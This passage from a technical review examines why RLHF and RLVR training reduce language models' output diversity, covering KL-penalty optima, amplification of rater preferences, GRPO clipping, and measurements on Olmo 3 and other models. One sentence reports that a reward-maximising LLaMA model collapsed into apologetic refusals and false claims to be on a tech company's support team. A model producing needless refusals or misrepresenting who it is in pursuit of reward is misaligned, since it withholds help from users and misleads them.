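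Rewarding only typicality would be equivalent to lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likelier outputs. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proves more generally that adding the starting model's log-likelihood to the reward has the same effect as changing that model's temperature. If log π0 is the whole reward and β = 1, the optimal model has the starting model's probabilities squared and rescaled to sum to 1. The four-output model's probabilities become roughly 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05. Its KL from the starting model is only 0.18 bits, but its entropy falls by 0.56 bits.

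A useful reward does not necessarily favor typical text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also cites a finding that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the likelihood range, which would weaken any simple correlation between quality and likelihood. And on a problem the starting model usually gets wrong, the correct answer may well be one of its less likely ones. A shared typicality bias can explain why training on several preference rewards reduces entropy at a similar rate, but a reward without that bias need not follow the same curve.

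### How the objective can specify a narrow model

Up to this point the size of the reward gaps has stayed in the background. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what the optimal model looks like at the settings developers use, and find that it is often narrow even with perfect optimization and unlimited compute. Their main tool is the ratio between two answers, in which the normalising constant cancels:

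log[π*(y1)/π*(y2)] = log[π0(y1)/π0(y2)] + [r(y1) − r(y2)]/β

A difference in reward therefore becomes an exponential difference in probability. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, the higher-reward answer ends up about 10^43 times as likely as the other. Few people would consider a gap of 0.1 from a learned reward model meaningful, but at the optimum it almost completely determines which of the two answers the model gives.

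When the two answers start with different probabilities, some value of β makes them equally likely at the optimum. In one simulation, the likelier of two good answers had a log-probability of −4.05 and a reward of 0.75, while the other had −5.95 and 1.0. The formula gives a crossover at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and the simulated preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. At β = 0.01, the formula gives the rarer answer about ten billion times the probability of the other. The optimum therefore gives both answers substantial probability only when β is large enough relative to the reward gap.

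Reversing the penalty to KL(π0‖π) reduces the amplification but does not remove it. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then has the form β·π0(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, then with the same β of 0.001 the better answer becomes about 200 times as likely as the weaker one, which keeps half a percent of the probability.

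GX-Chen and colleagues also show that equally rewarded answers keep their starting proportions at the optimum, for both directions of the KL penalty. They count this as a cause of collapse because the objective never raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one. That is reasonable if the goal is an even spread over all good answers, but a preserved ratio is not a loss compared with the starting model.

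Only the amplification of reward gaps, then, explains a loss of variety among good answers relative to the starting model. The amount of amplification depends on both the reward and β, and it can't be inferred from the measured KL. Once a single answer y has all the probability, the KL is −log π0(y) and the model has lost all of the starting entropy H(π0). Two collapsed models can therefore be 1 bit and 3 bits from the starting model, as in the first table, even though both have zero entropy.

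### Majority preferences raised to a power

In RLHF, the reward gaps come from disagreements between people. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) analyzes the case where a share p of raters prefers answer y to answer y′ and the rest prefer y′.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that a rater prefers y at exp(r(y))/[exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))]. A reward model that fits the raters perfectly must make this equal to p, so the reward gap is log[p/(1 − p)]. Putting that gap into the formula for the ratio of two answers gives

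π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π0(y)/π0(y′)]·[p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

Training therefore raises the odds among raters to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer y and the starting model is evenly split, the odds of 4 to 1 become about a million to 1 at β = 0.1, and the model gives y with probability 99.9999%. This probability is also very badly calibrated as an estimate of what people prefer.

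Slocum and colleagues suggest that this is how a model comes to use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even when raters have no strong preference between them. In their formula, a perfect tie leaves the starting ratio unchanged, but a slight preference can shift it greatly. If 51% of raters prefer one word, the optimal model uses it 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01.

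The next table applies both results to a question with two answers, in nats.

| Starting probability of y | Raters who prefer y | β | Final probability of y | KL(π‖π0) | Entropy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1 | 0.308 | 0.164 | −0.292 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.999999 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.99999 | 2.30 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.9999999 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
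| 0.9 | 50% | any | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.1 and the same raters, the model ends up nearly certain of y whether its starting probability of y is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. It moves more than twenty times as far in KL from 0.1 as from 0.9, but loses the same amount of entropy. From 0.5, it moves an intermediate distance and loses about twice as much entropy. With β = 1, the model that starts at 0.5 reproduces the raters' 80/20 split, while the one that starts at 0.1 becomes more varied. At lower values of β, the model that starts at 0.1 gets closer to an even split, reaches it at β ≈ 0.63, and becomes less varied below that.

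The starting model can also outweigh the raters' preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines the case of β = 1 and warns of "preference collapse" when the starting model is very lopsided. If the starting model gives y a probability of 1% and 80% of raters prefer y, the optimal model still gives y only about 4% of the time. Its entropy has gone up, but it fails to represent the raters because it still favors the answer that only a minority prefer.

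Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. They start from the identity at the top of this section, which shows that subtracting a KL penalty is the same as adding a bonus for entropy and a bonus for answers that are likely under π0. Both bonuses have weight β, so a developer can't raise one without the other. That is a fair criticism of the penalty's design, but it doesn't imply that a weaker penalty would preserve more diversity. The exponent is 1/β, so weakening the penalty amplifies the majority further. With no penalty, the optimal model would always give the majority answer.

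*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues, by contrast, that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every answer the starting model could give. The optimum does have this property, but a minority answer with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in a hundred samples.

The harm from amplification depends on why raters disagree. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that much of this may be random error. Where it is, amplifying the majority filters out mistakes, as a vote would. But when raters disagree over politics or taste, amplifying the majority erases views that a minority really holds.

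### Distance the reward does not require

All of these results describe optimal models, and actual training may end somewhere else. A theorem in Dymetman's note is useful for thinking about the difference. Let p be an optimal model and q any other model with the same average reward. Then

KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖π0)

The optimal model is therefore the closest to the starting model, π0, among all models that achieve that reward. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also derives this result. Any further distance a run covers, KL(q‖p), adds no reward. If the reward carries no information, the optimum is π0 itself, so none of the distance adds reward.

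An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues seems to show a model losing entropy for no gain in reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 otherwise. Across several values of β and repeated runs, all but one of the models trained with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer, most often "1", which the starting model already favoured. GX-Chen and colleagues present this as support for their theory. But under their formula, equal rewards preserve the starting ratio, so a model that never gives "2" is not at the optimum unless "2" was extremely rare to begin with, and a model that settled on "2" is certainly not at the optimum. If the starting model had split its valid answers 60/40, always answering "1" would add 0.51 nats of KL and remove 0.67 nats of entropy.

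Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They analyse plain gradient ascent on average reward, with no KL term, for a model that stores one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores to probabilities. The log-ratio of two answers i and j then changes at the rate

p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. If i and j earn the same reward and beat the average, the likelier one gains on the other simply because its probability multiplies its update.

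This effect can be large. If two correct answers start at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and a wrong one at 0.5, the optimal model would keep the correct answers at 60/40 however small β became. But the equation of Sinha and colleagues gives a split of roughly 83/17 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same process in a small simulation of GRPO with three correct outputs. The most likely correct output is sampled more often, receives larger expected updates and eventually takes most of the probability.

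Sinha and colleagues go further and call this collapse a structural consequence of maximising average reward, independent of the optimization algorithm. That seems too strong, because the collapse among equally good answers depends on the update rule at least as much as on the objective. Natural policy gradient maximises the same objective as standard policy gradient, but under it the log-ratio changes at the rate a_i − a_j, without weighting by the answers' probabilities, so two equally rewarded answers keep their ratio throughout.

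Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises a KL in the direction that tolerates missing parts of the target, so the model concentrates on some high-probability regions and neglects others. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this general line of argument, saying that the direction matters little if the model is flexible enough to match the target exactly. Kruszewski and colleagues propose a target that removes wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones. The standard objective with a binary reward leads to the same target as β approaches zero, so the two groups largely agree on the target but disagree about why training misses it.

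When the KL penalty coefficient β is zero, as in the many reasoning recipes that Lambert describes, no single distribution is optimal. Every distribution over correct answers earns the maximum reward, whether it spreads probability evenly or always repeats one solution. The starting probabilities and the update rule therefore determine which one training produces.

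## Measured diversity loss across training stages and rewards

Entropy counts two strings as different outcomes even if they differ only by a comma. To measure whether a model's answers vary meaningfully, researchers usually sample several answers to each prompt and score how different they are. The mathematical relationship between KL and entropy need not hold for these scores, so experiments have to test whether they fall as the model moves further from its starting point.

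### Four measures of diversity

The oldest measures count distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the number expected if the same amount of text were drawn at random from the vocabulary. This adjustment keeps long answers from looking repetitive merely because they are long. EAD measures variety in wording, so paraphrases of a single idea can score well.

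Embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turns each answer into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. A score near zero suggests the answers are nearly interchangeable, but two long answers on the same subject can have similar vectors even if they reach opposite conclusions.

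A third measure tests for those opposite conclusions with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another. On the most common scale, 0 means that the answers entail one another, 1 means that they are logically neutral, and a score above 1 means that they contradict one another on balance. A high score may come from a real range of views or from an incoherent model.

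The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different answers. It takes the table of similarities between answers, divides it by the number of answers, and returns the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. Eight copies each of two unrelated answers score 2 and have an embedding distance of 0.53. The score usually relies on the same vectors as embedding distance, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

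These measures can give very different results. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, applied all four to Olmo 3, a family of models with public weights and training data. The table compares their story-writing results for the pretrained model and two finished models: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly.

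| Measure | Pretrained | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD (wording) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Embedding distance (meaning) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| NLI (contradiction) | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Vendi score (effective number of stories) | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Someone who measured only wording would conclude that training more than tripled diversity. By embedding distance, it removed nearly two thirds.

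Even embedding distance can miss similarities that a reader would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories became less varied in their emotional arcs and types of opening, even when the models were trained with methods designed to preserve diversity.

None of the four measures accounts for quality, and random text would score well on most of them. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted only outputs good enough to use. They gave models 108 open-ended programming prompts and ran the programs on test inputs. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test, and two valid programs were equivalent if they produced the same outputs.

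By this standard, preference-trained models offered more diversity than pretrained or SFT models, but their valid programs alone were less varied. Both results can hold if preference-trained models write many more valid programs. For example, a pretrained model might write 100 programs, of which 10 run and 9 of those behave differently from one another, while a preference-trained model writes 80 that run, with 40 different behaviours. The second model offers more than four times as many distinct working programs, but each working program is much more likely to duplicate another. The number of distinct working programs matters more to someone collecting usable programs, while the rate of duplication is closer to what the distance claim is about.

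### RLHF compared with imitation

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared SFT and RLHF in an early controlled study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They used SFT to train LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with PPO, using a KL coefficient of 0.05 and a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. They then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

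After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and much closer in embedding distance, though the NLI measure did not change meaningfully. Kirk and colleagues published exact figures for a second set of models, OPT, in five sizes. In the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, embedding distance fell from 0.45 after SFT to 0.06 after RLHF, and EAD fell from 0.79 to 0.07. In the smallest, with 125 million parameters, embedding distance fell from 0.50 to 0.15.

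Kirk and colleagues also took one summary for each post and measured how much these summaries differed. This across-input diversity would fall if a model wrote in the same way whatever the post was about. It fell only slightly in the LLaMA model, and in the largest OPT model the embedding distance was 0.73 both before and after RLHF. After RLHF, that OPT model gave nearly the same summary each time it summarized a given post, but it still wrote different summaries for different posts.

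Best-of-16 selection with the same LLaMA reward model did not reduce across-input diversity in wording or embedding distance. Kirk and colleagues infer that the reward model alone cannot explain the fall after RLHF. The result is also consistent with diversity loss depending on how far the model moves, since best-of-16 usually moves a model much less than reinforcement learning does. But they sampled the best-of-16 candidates at a lower temperature, and they did not report how much the best-of-16 summaries of a single post varied, where RLHF had its large effect.

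For models trained to follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity in early tests, and they suspected that the measures work badly on long answers. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) later found a loss in such models. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they trained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on summarisation and on instruction-following. Embedding distance was 23% to 47% lower after RLHF than after SFT in all eight comparisons. The results for diversity of wording were less consistent. In the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on instructions, the plain count of distinct n-grams rose slightly after RLHF while EAD fell.

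### Why a stronger penalty sometimes reduced diversity

If distance moved causes the loss of diversity, a stronger KL penalty should reduce it. Kirk and colleagues tried KL coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 on the summarisation task and found instead that higher values gave less varied summaries of each post. The summaries were also generally worse.

This result is strange because the optimal model approaches the SFT model as β rises, and the SFT model was far more varied than any of the RLHF models in the main comparison. A β of 1 should leave the optimal model fairly close to the SFT model unless rewards differ by many units. The heavily penalised runs therefore probably stopped far from their optimum, and the result is better evidence about the training procedure than about the objective.

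Two other studies found that a stronger penalty preserved diversity. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) trains a model in rounds, each time selecting the best of 16 answers and fine-tuning the model on it with a KL penalty. With no penalty, a LLaMA 7B model earned the highest rewards but collapsed into very similar answers, which often included apologetic refusals, closing platitudes, and claims to be on the support team of a large technology company. With a penalty coefficient of 0.35, the reward was slightly lower and the answers were nearly as varied as the original model's. A sweep of coefficients from 0 to 0.5, with five random seeds, also showed that a penalty could combine high reward with varied answers, especially when training started from an instruction-tuned model.

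Sun and colleagues used PPO, as Kirk and colleagues had. When they raised β from 0.05 to 0.075 on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, diversity improved and the reward score fell.

Several differences could explain the conflict:

- *The direction of the penalty.* SuperHF penalises KL(π0‖π), which reacts more strongly to dropped answers than the KL(π‖π0) that PPO penalises. This might explain why SuperHF kept its variety, but Sun and colleagues used the same direction as Kirk and colleagues.
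- *The range of β.* Sun and colleagues compared two values that both lie between the second and third values in the earlier sweep. Diversity could rise from 0.05 to 0.075 and still be lower by 0.5.
- *The training procedure.* PPO estimates the penalty from sampled answers. At a high β, noise in that estimate could dominate the updates and push the model away from its optimum. SuperHF computes its penalty within an ordinary supervised loss, which may be more stable. None of these studies tested this explanation.
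- *The measure.* Mukobi and colleagues compared pairs of answers from the same dataset using METEOR, a score of textual overlap designed for machine translation. They seem to have paired answers to different prompts, which makes their measure closer to across-input diversity. A penalty might stop a model from reusing one stock reply everywhere without restoring the variety of its answers to a single question.
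- *Chance.* The error bars in the sweep by Kirk and colleagues show variation between posts, not between repeated training runs, so they don't show whether a second run at each β would give the same ordering.

Chance and the range of β are probably the most likely explanations for the disagreement with Sun and colleagues, because the two experiments were otherwise so similar.

Kirk and colleagues did not report the KL at the end of each run in the sweep, so we can't tell whether the sweep contradicts the distance claim. The runs with a high β lost more diversity. If they also finished closer to the SFT model, they would refute the within-reward claim in this setting. The claim would survive if they unexpectedly finished further away, but that would mean the penalty had failed to keep them close to the SFT model.

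Sun and colleagues also changed the reward, adding a curiosity bonus to the reward model's score. A small network predicts the language model's next internal state, and the bonus equals its prediction error, so the bonus is larger for unfamiliar text and shrinks as that text becomes familiar. The bonus is zero when the model picks its most likely token. On summarisation with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the bonus recovered about 37% of the distinct n-grams that RLHF had removed, but only about 18% of the lost embedding distance. The reward model's score rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.95. Changing what was rewarded therefore changed how much diversity was lost at the same β. Sun and colleagues did not compare KL, so the bonus may also have changed how far the model moved.

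### The dispute over whether RLHF is specifically to blame

The idea that RLHF makes models repetitive spread partly because of a mistake about how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002. In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, published a post about the model called *Mysteries of mode collapse*, where "mode collapse" means that a model becomes very confident in a few outputs. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97. Many readers blamed RLHF, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had fine-tuned the model to imitate highly rated samples.

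*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, repeated the test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and the model did not collapse onto 97. Across several similar prompts, no type of model consistently had the lowest entropy. The post suggests that RLHF may protect entropy through its KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks. It supports this with a proof that two models with a small KL divergence between them must have similar entropies, with the caveat that the constants in the bound may be too large for it to matter in practice.

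Commenters on the post found two weaknesses. The original comparison used the wrong pretrained model, and correcting this removed the clearest case in which the pretrained model had the lowest entropy. One commenter also objected that next-token entropy can stay high even when every story ends in a wedding party, because the events leading up to the party can be worded in many ways. In that commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 was far harder than its predecessor to steer away from one kind of poem. The post's author had tried comparing whole answers by their embeddings but gave up when similar answers had embeddings that were far apart.

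Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF greatly reduced the output diversity of models that had already been through SFT, which supports the commenter. But they used the SFT model as their baseline, so they could not show how much diversity SFT itself had removed. Settling the dispute requires measuring diversity at every stage, starting with the pretrained model.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

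Karouzos and colleagues measured output diversity in 13 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and removed any reasoning before measuring, so the scores cover only the final answers.

The models come from three lines of training. Think was trained with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Instruct started from Think's SFT model, had another round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and then went through DPO and reinforcement learning of its own. The RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each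 stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of diversity came from imitation during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to Think's narrow SFT data, since two related teachers tend to produce similar completions and a model that imitates them well will be similarly narrow. This is plausible, but the two SFT datasets also differ in format and content, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

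The result is hard to reconcile with the view that reward training causes most of the diversity loss, but it could fit the view that the loss depends on how far training moves a model from its pretrained version. Millions of SFT examples may have moved Think a long way, though Karouzos and colleagues did not measure KL. Shenfeld and colleagues found in their own experiments that SFT moved models further than reinforcement learning did.

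Instruct's second round of SFT is harder to explain by distance from the pretrained model. The round began with a model that retained only 38% of the pretrained model's diversity, and training on the new data raised that to 62%. If this round moved the model further from the pretrained one, diversity rose as distance increased. But the new examples dropped the reasoning format, so the round may instead have moved the model partway back. Only a KL measurement could distinguish the two possibilities.

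The effect of the later stages depends heavily on the model that enters them. DPO removed 23 points of diversity from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had little diversity left. Both lines used the same reinforcement learning method, with no KL penalty, yet average diversity rose by 4 points in Think and fell by 5 in Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 37 points in this stage, while Think barely changed. The algebra of entropy allows for such differences, so any figure for the diversity lost to a method such as DPO must specify the starting model.

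Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think gives uniform answers because it reasons first. They suppressed the reasoning and concluded that diversity did not recover on any task. Their figures support this for most tasks but not for summarisation, where embedding distance roughly doubled on all three datasets (from 0.161 to 0.323 for Reddit posts). The summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may have been of little use. Still, some of Think's narrowness in summarisation depends on how the model generates its answers.

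### How much of the loss was the removal of errors

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, and few people would object to that loss. To separate it from other losses of diversity, Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all answers with the diversity of correct ones on six tasks where a program can check the result. If diversity falls as much among correct answers as among all answers, removing errors does not explain the loss.

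They report that 83% of the loss was genuine narrowing on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about format. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for the short programming problems in MBPP, and under 10% for those in HumanEval. The same calculation for the final Instruct model, based on figures in their appendix, gives 91% for IFEval, 60–70% for mathematics, 62% for MBPP and 10% for HumanEval. The two sets mostly agree, but the 38% for MBPP looks like the share due to removed errors, not narrowing.

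The method is also biased because it needs at least two correct answers from a model to include a problem. A weak model is therefore measured mainly on problems that are easy for it, and a strong model on nearly all problems. If correct solutions to harder problems vary more, the calculation understates the narrowing.

Majority voting provides a check that doesn't depend on embeddings. When the pretrained model answered each GSM8K problem 16 times and only its most common answer was scored, its accuracy rose from 56% to 80%. Think's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4%. Much of that difference arises because Think had few errors left to correct. But on a set of algebra problems, a model trained only on mathematics rewards and Think with its reasoning suppressed were both about 49% accurate before voting. The mathematics-only model had twice the diversity among its correct answers and gained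 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think.

### Four rewards from one starting model

The RL-Zero models come closest to a test of the equal-distance claim, because developers trained the same pretrained model on four kinds of reward. The next table gives each model's embedding distance as a percentage of the pretrained model's, calculated from Karouzos and colleagues' task-by-task results.

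| Reward | All 15 tasks | Without Alpaca and CRUXEval | Three mathematics tasks | Three code tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 99% | 96% | 101% | 119% |
| Mathematics | 95% | 95% | 93% | 97% |
| Code | 88% | 92% | 94% | 90% |
| General | 87% | 90% | 82% | 100% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that more specific rewards remove more diversity, and that pass-or-fail tests of code remove the most. The table only weakly supports this. The general reward reduced overall diversity at least as much as the code reward did, although it did not reduce diversity on code tasks.

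Excluding two tasks also shrinks the gap between the most and least damaging rewards from 12 points to about 6. On one, CRUXEval, where a model predicts a program's output, the instruction-following reward doubled embedding distance. On the other, Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, three of the rewards cut embedding distance by about half but barely changed the Vendi score, which suggests that a few unusual answers may be responsible for the drop.

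The high retention may also reflect how little these models changed. The four RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for Think. A judge model rated their stories about as good as the pretrained model's. If diversity loss depends on distance moved and these models hardly moved, they should have lost hardly any diversity. Their average retention of 93% is therefore weak evidence that reward training is harmless.

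A later version of the code model, from Olmo 3.1, trained for more steps and had a first-try success rate of 66.5% on HumanEval, compared with 2.7% for the earlier version. On seven tasks outside mathematics and programming, excluding Alpaca, the later version kept 93% of the pretrained model's embedding distance, while the earlier one kept 88%. If longer training moved the later version further from the pretrained model, then the model that moved further lost less diversity under the same type of reward, which contradicts the within-reward claim. But the two versions may differ in other ways.

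On HumanEval, embedding distance across all answers was slightly higher for the later model than for the pretrained model (0.439 compared with 0.411), but across correct answers it was lower (0.071 compared with 0.123). Measuring only the full set of answers would have hidden this narrowing on the task where the model had improved most.

None of the studies by Kirk, Mukobi, Sun, Karouzos and their colleagues plots diversity against measured KL for two or more rewards, so none tests the equal-distance claim directly. The differences between the RL-Zero models could come from the rewards themselves or from how far each reward moved its model. The Olmo 3 checkpoints are public, so anyone could estimate each model's KL from the pretrained model on a shared set of prompts and check whether models that moved equally far lost equal amounts of diversity.

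## Entropy collapse under correct and random rewards

The comparison of RL-Zero models could not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of distance. Scoring answers by coin flip makes the two easier to separate, because the reward then favors no particular kind of answer. Researchers have tried this with RLVR, which is prone to entropy collapse, a fall in entropy until the model is nearly deterministic. Their results depend on clipping, a detail of the training algorithm.

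### How one RLVR update works

Most of these experiments use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt from the current model, usually 8 or 16. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and many versions also divide this by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so with the division each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

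Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, even if the token didn't affect whether the answer was right. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

GRPO is a variant of PPO, which estimates advantages with a separate network instead of a group average. Sampling long answers is slow, so both algorithms usually make several updates from one batch of answers. The model changes after the first of these updates, so for each token the algorithm computes a ratio w, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the batch. Without clipping, a token with advantage A would contribute w·A to the objective. PPO and GRPO use this instead:

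min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A)

The clip function replaces w with the nearest limit when w is outside the range. Developers often set both ε values to 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2. With upper clipping, a token with positive A gets no more upward push once w passes 1.2, because raising w further no longer improves the objective. Lower clipping likewise stops the downward push on a token with negative A once w drops below 0.8.

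A token that began the batch at a probability of 0.5 reaches the upper clipping limit at 0.6, while one that began at 0.001 reaches it at 0.0012. Clipping limits only changes since the start of the latest batch, so it does not bound the KL divergence from the starting model.

### Is lost entropy the price of accuracy?

Cui and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a model's performance under RLVR can be predicted from its entropy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give the relationship as

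R = −a·exp(H) + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants, with a greater than zero. Performance rises as entropy falls and reaches its maximum, b − a, when no entropy remains. A model that uses up its entropy early therefore stops improving early. If this law held generally, the loss of entropy would depend on how much the model had improved at its task, whatever distance it had moved.

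Experiments with the clipping limits suggest a looser relationship than this. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems with 15 combinations of the two limits. Models with more entropy had higher pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct, but average accuracy had no clear relationship with entropy.

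They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with three runs per setting. Removing the upper limit raised pass@32 from 53.5% to 58.5%, averaged over four benchmarks, while average accuracy hardly changed (38.0% with the limit and 38.2% without). Removing the lower limit instead reduced pass@32 to 50.2% and accuracy to 35.6%, although the runs varied enough that these smaller differences are uncertain. The formula may describe training under one recipe quite well, but the amount of entropy a model loses in reaching a given accuracy does not seem to be fixed.

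### Fewer answers to questions the model never solved

With correct rewards, the model also loses diversity on questions for which it has never earned a reward. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on two sets of mathematics questions, one of 7,500 easier questions and one of 3,840 harder ones. They counted how many questions each model had solved so far during training and how many different final answers it had given. They then made the same counts for the same number of answers drawn from the untrained models.

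The model in training solved questions faster at first than repeated sampling from the untrained model, but solved fewer in the end. It also gave fewer different answers, including on questions it had so far always answered incorrectly.

The loss of diversity on unsolved questions is surprising because when every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so only the KL penalty acted directly on those questions. If each question had its own parameters, the model would have kept answering the unsolved ones as it did before training. Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing learned on solved questions spreads to the unsolved ones.

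Some of the gap could have another cause, because the questions still unsolved in training may differ from those the untrained model failed to solve. The narrowing was also far from complete, since models trained with ordinary GRPO still averaged 4.8 different answers per eight attempts on unsolved questions and 2.3 on solved ones.

In this experiment, Song and colleagues trained only on answers from the current model, so w was always 1 and neither clipping limit could take effect. Correct rewards can therefore reduce diversity without clipping. Because of how they estimated the KL penalty, in practice it penalised dropped answers more heavily, through KL(π0‖π), but their models still lost answers.

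### Losing variety after accuracy has levelled off

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), sampling eight answers per problem and using no KL penalty. The table gives the average of two difficult benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. The starting model's averages were calculated from its results on each benchmark.

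| Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The first five epochs raised single-attempt accuracy by about 11 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.5 points. The next fifteen lowered pass@256 by another 4.6 points but raised single-attempt accuracy by only 0.4.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues explain this through pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a problem the model solves with probability p on each attempt. At p = 1/8, pass@256 is already within about 10^−15 of 1. Once a model solves a problem in one of its eight training attempts, more training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. They call this overtraining. By the end of their run, the model solved 64.3% of the training problems in at least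 seven of eight attempts, up from 16.0% early on.

However, p may not be close to 1/8 just because a model succeeds once in eight attempts. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each attempt will sometimes do the same, and its pass@256 is only 23%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues allow for this by averaging over the values of p that could have produced the observed successes. A small rise in p is then expected to improve pass@256 about 32 times more for a problem with no successes than for a problem with one. The argument still holds, though a problem with one success has slightly more to gain than the simple calculation implies.

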